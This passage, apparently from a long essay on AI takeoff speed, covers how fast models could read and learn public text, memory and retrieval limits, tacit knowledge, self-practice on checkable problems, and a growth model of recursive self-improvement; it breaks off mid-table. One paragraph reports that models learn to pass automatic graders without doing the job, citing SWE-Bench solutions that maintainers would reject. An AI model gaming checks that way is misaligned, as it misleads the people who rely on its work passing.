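OpenAI's actual reading times could be much shorter, because 19 trillion is an estimate of the tokens its models write. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it must write its answer one token at a time. In a simplified example from Epoch AI, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serves about 870 requests at once. For each request, it takes 0.9 seconds to read 8,000 tokens and 1.3 seconds to write 1,000, so reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. Even if the chips reach only 65% of their peak speed, 1,000 of these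 racks could read the whole indexed web in a little over a day. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of them by the end of 2025.

Keeping up with new text would be easier still. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, or at most 1.4 trillion a day. OpenAI could have read all of it with about 7% of its 2025 capacity.

If reading were enough for learning, an AI could absorb whatever it had not yet learned from public text in the first month of takeoff. But a leading AI will probably have read most of the useful public text before takeoff starts. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by 2024 contained 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would have reached 60 to 90 trillion tokens in 2026, which is within the estimated range for the size of the useful part of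 the indexed web. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation, because several leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets.

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach the limit somewhat later, between 2026 and 2032, because a model gains from training on the same text several times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, which summarises the updated work, counts those repetitions and estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

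### Why reading is not the same as learning

Reading text during inference does not change a model's parameters. If OpenAI spent 27 days running the whole indexed web through one of its models, the only new information available to the model at the end would be what was in its current prompt or its notes. A prompt of 128,000 tokens can hold only about one four-billionth of the indexed web.

Developers can give an AI the use of a text in four ways:

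| Method | Cost | How long the knowledge lasts | Use in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model on it | Very high, and often three months or more | For the life of the model, in every copy | Good for facts that appear often and in many forms, poor for rare ones |
| Training an existing model further | Days or weeks for a large body of text, plus the work of preparing it | Until later training disrupts it | Good after varied examples, poor after repetition |
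| Putting the text in the prompt | Low for one use, but every copy incurs it again | Until the prompt ends | Usually the best, for a limited amount of text |
| Searching for it when needed | Low for each search | As long as the archive exists | Good if the AI knows what to look for |

Once knowledge is in the parameters, every copy can use it without extra computing resources, whereas long prompts greatly reduce the number of AI workers the same chips can run.

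Search avoids most of that work, but the AI needs some reason to search. Suppose the answer to a problem in battery design is in a paper about frog skin. An AI that has learned both subjects might see the connection, but one that relies on search would first have to think of looking up frog skin.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares ways of adapting a model when new subjects keep arriving or the facts keep changing. Prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing the prompt made models more efficient but not much better at learning new tasks. An AI can therefore use a few hundred pages quickly by having them in its prompt, but this is a poor replacement for years of accumulated learning.

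### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge fits into a model's parameters. They invented up to 20 million people, chose a birth date, university, employer and other details for each at random, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Because the details were random, a model couldn't infer them from other information, so the researchers could calculate how many bits it must have stored to predict them as accurately as it did.

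The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared only 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits and gives a range of 2 to 4.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which together contain about 20.5 billion words. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.6, can hold over 140 times as many bits.

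That may still be too little for the web. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia and the textbooks contain at most about half a bit of knowledge per token. If the useful part of the indexed web were equally dense, it would hold 26 to 104 trillion bits, and a model would need 13 to 52 trillion parameters to store it all. Web pages repeat one another a lot, so the true requirement is probably much lower. Such estimates also vary widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts, from 100 passes over it.

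Too little repetition is a more immediate problem than limited storage. The name of the American capital appears in thousands of contexts, but a new result in chemistry may appear in one paper that few others discuss. Mixing in junk text makes this worse. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful token, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half. An AI that reads the web once will therefore learn widely repeated facts much better than specialist ones, though the specialist ones are probably more useful to an AI that already knows the basics.

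### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

A model can also learn a fact but be able to use it only in some situations. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models often learn facts in only one direction. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they trained a model on sentences about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When they gave the model the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

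Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that this problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and certain other phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute.

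In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail to store such facts or fail to retrieve them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could use the fact elsewhere, they asked about it without the passage, in both directions and in different wordings.

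GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without time to think, they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when they could choose from a list of answers, so the reversed facts were stored but hard to recall.

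These results support the 2014 objection for Wikipedia, since leading models had already stored almost all of it. They also show a kind of content overhang that is missing from the objection. If an AI can recover stored knowledge by thinking for longer, extra chips let it do so immediately, without new training. The gain is limited, because thinking left at least a third of the retrieval failures unsolved. Wikipedia is also a favourable test, because developers tend to prioritise it in training. Models have probably stored much less of the specialist literature.

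### Studying a text by rewriting it

People who want to remember a book may reread it, but they also test themselves, explain it in their own words and connect it with things they already know. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model do something similar. For each document, the model proposed several ways of studying it, such as arranging the events on a timeline or making up a quiz, and then wrote new texts by following each proposal. The researchers then trained a model on these texts.

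The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and compared Active Reading with simpler methods. One test used obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the other used questions about companies' financial reports. For each test, they trained the model on the documents that contained the answers.

| Method | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7% | 6% |
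| Repeating the documents | 16% | 10% |
| Paraphrasing them | 26% | 18% |
| Writing questions and answers about them | 48% | 17% |
| Active Reading | 66% | 25% |
| No further training, documents in the prompt | 66% | 44% |

The original model had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia several times, yet it answered only 7% of the Wikipedia questions. After Active Reading, it did as well as if it had the articles in its prompt. On the financial questions, many of which require calculation or other reasoning, it still did much worse than a model with the documents in its prompt. Active Reading had helped it recall facts more than reason with them.

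The method also worked less well as the amount of text grew. When Lin and colleagues added four and then sixteen times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They largely solved this by making bigger changes to the parameters at each step and mixing in more ordinary training text. They then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, which produced a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered factual questions better than Meta's own 405-billion-parameter model.

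A trillion tokens is about 170 times the length of the English Wikipedia. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, its models could write that much in 76 minutes, but training on it takes longer. A cluster that can train a model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days could train it on a trillion in four and a half days, or nine if developers mix in an equal amount of ordinary text to prevent forgetting. So an AI company could train a leading model on an encyclopedia, or the literature of a large scientific field, in a week or two.

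Studying the useful part of the indexed web in the same way would take much longer. The models would have to write 8,500 to 34,000 trillion tokens, which would take OpenAI 1.2 to 4.9 years at its 2025 rate. If its capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world as a whole, it would take nine to nineteen months. Training on the new text would take additional compute. An AI that needed to learn quickly would study only the most valuable texts, and its gains would depend largely on how well it chose them.

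### Learning one fact after another

So far, developers have collected a large body of text and trained a model on all of it at once. An AI that works on research every day would ideally also learn each new result as it arrives, without forgetting earlier ones. Researchers call this *continual learning*, and models are still bad at it.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on the same statement of each fact in two fixed formats. In another, they used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and practical consequences.

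After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. The original model got 91% right when the relevant fact was in its prompt, although the researchers marked those answers more leniently.

How well the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. In a separate test, they taught it one fact and then ten others. The model correctly answered only 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when they taught the later ten with repeated statements, compared with 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

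Traces of the forgotten facts remained. In 54 cases where the repeated-statement model failed every question about a fact, the researchers measured the probability it assigned to the original statement. In half of these cases, that probability kept at least 69% of the increase from training. Some of this forgetting therefore looks like the retrieval failures in leading models. The experiment used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a leading model might retain more, but this model also had only twenty facts to learn.

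*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model is trained to choose which of its own layers to change for each new text, with a reward for learning the text and a penalty for forgetting earlier ones. The model then has to answer from its parameters, without searching for the texts. If a method like this worked well in leading models, an AI's copies could add what they learned each day to a shared set of parameters. That would remove one of the main delays in the fast account of takeoff.

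Until then, developers can limit forgetting by training on new material together with a large amount of old text, which is also part of making a new version. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argued against Bostrom in 2018 that the time between versions of an AI matters more than how quickly one version can absorb data. With present methods, the two are partly the same. An AI can read a year's research papers within hours and use some of them through its prompt or by searching, but it may not know them thoroughly until its developers finish the next round of training.

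### What a knowledge exam leaves out

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic subjects. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model had answered 8% of the full set correctly. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. Tools can let a model look things up or run calculations, so the second score doesn't measure only what is stored in the model's parameters.

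The amount of useful public text didn't grow ninefold in those 22 months. Much of the improvement probably came from better reasoning, better use of tools and training on more specialised material. If so, the models of early 2025 already had access to much of the knowledge they needed but couldn't yet use it well enough. Developers have been using up that part of the content overhang through successive model releases for almost two years, and some of it remains.

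Even a perfect score would show only that an AI had caught up with the people who wrote the exam, who had to know the answers, and takeoff requires it to go much further. An exam question also states the problem clearly and has a definite answer, whereas a researcher has to choose a problem, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide when a result is good enough to rely on. Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee in the same month that Anthropic published the model's exam score.

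How much an AI gains from reading may depend on what the texts contain as well as how thoroughly it learns them. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* suggested that descriptions of a world without a given AI may help that AI less than records of what it, or a similar AI, has done. People's accounts of how they solved a problem reflect human memory, speed and tools. An AI that can run a thousand copies of itself needs to know how best to divide a project among them, and nobody could have written that down before such AIs existed.

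## Obtaining knowledge that is not written down

An AI that had read everything public would still lack private records, undiscovered facts, and *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people use but have not written down. The time needed to obtain these would vary enormously.

| Missing knowledge | How an AI could get it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private records | Buy access, or work for whoever holds them | Hours to read, but often weeks or months to get permission |
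| Tacit knowledge | Question people who have it, watch them, or practise | Days to years |
| Undiscovered facts that follow from known ones | Calculate or prove them | Hours to months for problems within its reach |
| Undiscovered facts about the physical or social world | Run experiments, or act and observe the results | Days to decades |

### Private records

An AI could read a company's private files as quickly as public ones, so the delay would come from getting access to them. AI developers' spending on outside data has already risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Tom Reed, who used to work at the AI policy institute GovAI, expects the owners of such data to gain a great deal of bargaining power. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), he names Ukraine as a country already using its data to bargain.

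An AI company can use its own code, failed experiments and internal discussions without negotiating for access. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other jobs, partly because AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. An AI therefore starts with many of the private records it needs to improve AI, but very few of those it needs to run a chip factory.

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

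In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. Someone who had already built one could put together a simple version in a few days. But Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

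Secrecy was part of the problem. The early papers were mainly meant to establish who had been first, and some competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Yet even open laboratories couldn't explain everything, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people thought insignificant at the time. For another model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, but two others built working lasers with cruder ones. One filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and the other used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

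Some know-how takes far longer to spread. Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western laboratories first succeeded in repeating the measurements in 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

The laser study doesn't prove that written instructions are never enough. Collins allows that a laboratory could reinvent the device without any help. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He also mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, though one American laboratory that used it began by phoning the people who wrote it.

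### What would carry over to an AI

An AI could call the laboratory too, and might ask better questions than a visiting physicist. But it couldn't ask about the transformer if nobody there knew it mattered. It would also need a robot or a person to file the electrodes. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, give special weight to the bodily skill needed to build and handle equipment, which an AI that has only read about a laboratory has never practised.

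Other kinds of tacit knowledge have been easier for AI to acquire. In 1974 Collins gave the example of knowing how to use the letter x in algebra. The letter means the same thing in chalk as in print, and on any day of the week, but a capital X sometimes means something else. He thought it might be impossible to state all such rules, but language models have learned to follow them from millions of examples. In a later book, which Keith Taber reviewed, Collins argued that much tacit knowledge belongs to a society as a whole and that machines lack it. Models have acquired at least the part of this knowledge that shows in how people write.

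AIs also have a large advantage in passing on what they know. A physicist who has learned to build the laser has to teach the next one in person. Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, as quoted on a web page about his work, reports that nobody built the laser with help from a "middle man". If an AI learns by practice and its developer trains the result into its parameters, anyone who copies the file copies the skill, including the parts that nobody could explain. If the AI only writes notes, its copies are much like the laboratories that had only papers.

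AI research needs less manual skill than building a laser. Much of the apparatus is software, which an AI can copy exactly, and software can log every setting used in an experiment. The remaining tacit knowledge is mostly judgement, such as knowing which experiment to run next or when to distrust a good result.

### Too few examples to learn from

Developers are also running short of training material. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of AI progress. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are.

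Reed thinks the shortage is already severe for most kinds of work, because text usually describes a task without recording how someone did it. Computer code is an exception, since the text is the finished work. He compares training a model on writing about business or politics to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model trained this way may learn to give advice that sounds good but still do the work badly.

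Models also need far more examples than people do. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models learn about a millionth as much as people do from each example during training. The ratio depends on what one counts. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has read about 6,000 times as much as a person could in a lifetime, and it has learned about many more subjects. Transformer contrasts the roughly 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive with the vastly larger driving data the robotaxi company Waymo needed. But a sixteen-year-old has already spent more than 70,000 waking hours seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do.

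Models learn much more efficiently from a prompt than from training. A model that reads about an invented card game can often play it immediately. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores 35 million times as much information per token in its working memory as it stores in its parameters during training. This figure measures storage rather than understanding, but it helps explain why models use prompts so well and why long prompts take up so much memory.

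Tom Davidson told Transformer that he expects AI to match people's learning efficiency fairly quickly, since the human brain shows that efficient learning is possible. He thinks that once an AI had learned how to learn by doing digital tasks, it would need only a little real-world data to move into other fields. Reed answers that efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

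For many jobs, however, developers could collect data within months. Chip engineers learn from colleagues, machines and mistakes, and an AI that learned as efficiently as they do could learn from the same things. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add several years to takeoff. If Davidson is right about how efficiently AI could learn, the wait might be closer to the length of one apprenticeship, and only one copy of the AI would have to complete it.

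### Practising where answers can be checked

In some fields, a model can produce its own examples:

1. A developer collects problems and a program that can tell whether an answer is right.
2. The model attempts each problem many times.
3. The program identifies the attempts that succeed.
4. The developer trains the model to make attempts like those more likely.
5. The improved model tries harder problems.

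Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. If training on such successes raises the rate to one in 50, the next 1,000 attempts produce about 20 successes, so the model has much more to learn from. If the model never succeeds, it learns nothing this way and needs easier problems first. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which came close to a gold medal at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, creates easier problems for itself. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that its developers trained it on about 80 million mathematical statements. When it works on a new problem, it also invents and attempts millions of similar ones to find a strategy for it.

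The economics blog Noahpinion quotes Patel's observation that wherever AIs could check their answers and practise thousands of times, they went from worse than most people to better than anyone within a few years. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), says that besides having a way to check its answers, the AI must be able to start again from the same point and make many attempts efficiently.

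This may be part of the reason AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but that takes a lot of work. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of human experts limits how fast it can make good environments. Patel expects AI to take over much of this work as it gets better at programming.

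A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the job. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on SWE-Bench, a programming test. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that designing measures an AI can't game is most of the work of building a general AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies that AI research already has good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

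He also reports a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. An AI could do both without first becoming an expert in law or medicine, so the data shortage is less of an obstacle to improving AI in general. But an AI could get better at predicting text without knowing which drone will work on a battlefield.

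### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that AI can go beyond what people have written. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By autumn 2026, AI had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and had produced hundreds of other important results.

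The proof of the Riemann hypothesis built on published work. In 1969 the mathematician Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two worked on the proof for about six weeks and that Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it. They could not have found these new arguments by reading, because nobody knew them yet.

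Automatic checking made this possible. A person would need about 24 working years just to read the proof's 17 million lines at ten seconds each, but the Lean community certified it in a day. Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people had in mind, so two independent tools compared Alpöge's statement with the standard version in Mathlib, Lean's public library, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Less than a week after the announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude had cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

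Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. In the Riemann proof, the question was 167 years old and Alpöge suggested the approach. Patel accepts the limitation but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know what makes a model better and don't need a deep theory of why. That is a good reason to expect fast progress on well-defined problems in AI research, but a weaker reason to expect it in biology, because an AI can't deduce how a cell will respond to a new drug the way it can deduce a theorem.

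### When every experiment takes a month

Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in fields such as biology can be slow, noisy or expensive. Suppose a research project takes 20 rounds, and in each round people spend a month analysing the last result and planning the next experiment, which then takes a month to run. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would do each month of analysis and planning in 43 minutes.

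| Project | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 rounds | 20 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| AI, 20 rounds | 14 hours | 20 months | About 20 months |
| AI that needs only 5 rounds | 4 hours | 5 months | About 5 months |
| AI, 20 rounds, one-minute experiments | 14 hours | 20 minutes | About 15 hours |

The thousandfold increase in thinking speed only halves the length of the project. If each experiment takes a minute, as some software tests do, the same AI finishes almost a thousand times as fast as people would. When experiments are slow, the AI can save more time only by needing fewer rounds of them, either by choosing better experiments or by running many at once. Running many at once helps if the AI is comparing a hundred recipes and a hundred sets of equipment are available, but it helps less if the AI needs the result of one experiment to choose the next.

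The history of astronomy suggests that good judgement can save a lot of waiting. Greek critics rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because the stars would then appear to shift during the year. Astronomers first measured that shift in 1838, some 2,000 years later, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, but they had accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun long before then. They accepted it even though Copernicus's model at first made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, as Patel notes in his interview with the mathematician Terence Tao. A training method that kept only the most accurate model would have discarded Copernicus's model. An AI with excellent scientific judgement might therefore need only five rounds instead of 20, but practice on problems with quick answers may not teach it that judgement.

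An AI could also replace some experiments with simulations. Given two hours each with an unfamiliar Atari game, the program EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one. The simulations help only if its model of the game is good enough. One of the laser's builders told Collins that he had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked, so a simulation based on any of them could have been badly wrong. Reed similarly argues that nobody can know what customers will choose until someone offers them the choice.

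### Pooling what millions of copies learn

Patel used to stress that AI can learn some skills only on the job, but he also saw that it might learn them quickly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he imagined billions of copies doing different jobs and then merging what they had learned.

AI workers could gain a great deal from sharing experience in work that varies from case to case. Suppose a certain machine fault occurs once in 10,000 working days, so that a human engineer sees it about once in a 40-year career. A million AI workers would together see it 100 times a day, and if they could share the experience, each would soon know more about it than any human engineer. Skills that take people decades to acquire because the important cases are rare could take an AI days or weeks.

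So far, companies do this only in narrow ways. The programming tool Cursor has a model that learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing from all of them, which is what suggested edits programmers accept. In most jobs, different copies learn different things, such as how a particular office works or how a particular client likes contracts written. Each copy gets too few examples for ordinary training, and teaching a model one thing after another can make it forget what it learned earlier, as the experiments with invented facts showed.

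Patel describes a possible solution called *self-distillation*. After a long session, a copy of the model makes better decisions because its prompt contains a week of experience. The developer then trains the original model to make the same decisions without that prompt. This requires a copy that has learned the right things, but not a program that can check the answers. Patel suggests that by the end of 2027 people might give an AI a thumbs up after a week's work, and the base model would then absorb what the AI had learned. A six-month takeoff would allow 26 of these weekly rounds.

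Copies can pool experience in this way only if people give them real work and let the developer learn from it. A company that kept its AI inside a data centre would collect plenty of experience of AI research but almost none of courtrooms, factories or elections. Even a million copies working in those places would have to wait for a verdict or an election result before they could learn from it.

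## Modelling whether AI research done by AI speeds up or fades

A developer that finds a better way of training AI can use it on the next model without waiting for a new factory or an outside decision, and that model can then look for further improvements. This loop, in which each generation of AI helps more with building the next, is called *recursive self-improvement*. If the loop keeps accelerating while the stock of chips stays about the same, the result is a *software-only intelligence explosion*. But each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find, so the loop might slow down instead. Economists have an equation for weighing these effects, and much of the recent work on takeoff speed uses some version of it.

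### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. One way to put a number on A is by the compute that training takes. If developers can train a model as good as last year's with half the compute, A has doubled.

The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. If β is 0, every doubling takes a year.

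The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up research. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1 but about 1.6 if λ is 0.7.

In Bostrom's terms, E^λ is the optimization power and A^(β−1) is the recalcitrance, which stays constant when β is 1. λ and β can in principle be estimated from data, unlike Bostrom's two quantities.

### When AI supplies the labour

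Once AI does all the research, E grows with A. If a software improvement halves the compute each AI worker uses, the same chips can run twice as many workers, so E doubles. An improvement might instead halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, which lets the developer train a more capable model on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that this also amounts to doubling the workforce, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Under that assumption, E = kA in both cases, where k is a constant.

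Each doubling of A now slows research by a factor of 2^β, because ideas are harder to find, and speeds it up by a factor of 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled. Putting kA in place of E and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β. The ratio r = λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

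An AI workforce can grow far faster than a human one. Chan and colleagues calculate that even at the current rate of efficiency improvements, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

### The same r at two speeds

In Chan and colleagues' main example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Research reaches ten times its starting pace after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. Progress that would have taken a year at the original pace then takes about five weeks.

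Halving both exponents, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, leaves r unchanged, but each doubling now takes 87% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up takes 17 doublings and about 32 months. Takeoff speed therefore can't be estimated from r alone, because r is the ratio of λ to β and determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them.

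| λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 18 months | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 26 months | 32 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 45 months | Never |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% | 136 months | Never |

The second row is probably more realistic than the first. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplication among the things that could slow an intelligence explosion. A λ of 1.40 may partly reflect something else that grew with the number of researchers, such as compute.

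In the first row, the equation also gives infinite software quality after 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips have a limited speed.

### A burst that fades

In the last row of the table, where r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The tenth takes 29 months, and the ten together take more than eleven years.

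All four rows start at today's pace, as if AI had replaced the human researchers one for one. But the first AI that can do all the research might arrive with a much larger workforce. Suppose research labour increases tenfold on the first day and there is enough compute for everyone's experiments. With λ at 0.7, progress immediately becomes five times as fast. With β at 1, it then slows and returns to its original pace after about 16 months. By then the software is 215 times as good as at the start, an improvement that would otherwise have taken almost three years.

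An r below 1 rules out progress that keeps accelerating by itself, but it doesn't rule out a year or more of very rapid improvement.

### Estimating r from past research

If software has been improving at a steady percentage rate, the extra researchers must have exactly made up for ideas becoming harder to find. In that case r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. If efficiency triples every year while research labour doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If research labour also triples, r is 1.

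We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, because many pairs of values fit the same history. Separating them requires data from periods when the workforce grew unusually quickly or slowly. This ambiguity is a serious gap in the evidence, since the timing of a takeoff depends on which pair is correct.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from historical data on three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues averaged their results to get 1.40 and 1.01. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each area. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes from historical evidence that the feedback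 could overcome diminishing returns.

Ho and Whitfill counted authors in one field, which can bias their estimate of r. If ideas from a faster-growing neighbouring field drove some of the progress, they underestimated the growth in labour and their r is too high. Ideas from a slower-growing field would make it too low.

Compute is a bigger problem, because it grew rapidly throughout the period and some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Estimating r from this period means attributing the whole gain to research, although the gain also required more chips. In a software-only explosion the stock of chips would hardly grow, so r would probably be lower than the historical estimates.

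Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case in which an AI's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising software quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising software quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

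The estimates of r may also be too low. Most of them leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better use of tools. They may also undervalue more capable AI, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

### How fast software is improving

The calculation also depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how much software efficiency improves in a year. For the first stage of training, one study finds a threefold improvement, and another finds 2.5-fold for the largest models but 1.5-fold for small ones. Estimates that include every stage of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the first stage add a further threefold gain each year.

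The table shows how long a tenfold speed-up would take for different rates of improvement.

| Improvement in efficiency per year | First doubling | Tenfold speed-up, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 | Tenfold speed-up, λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|---|
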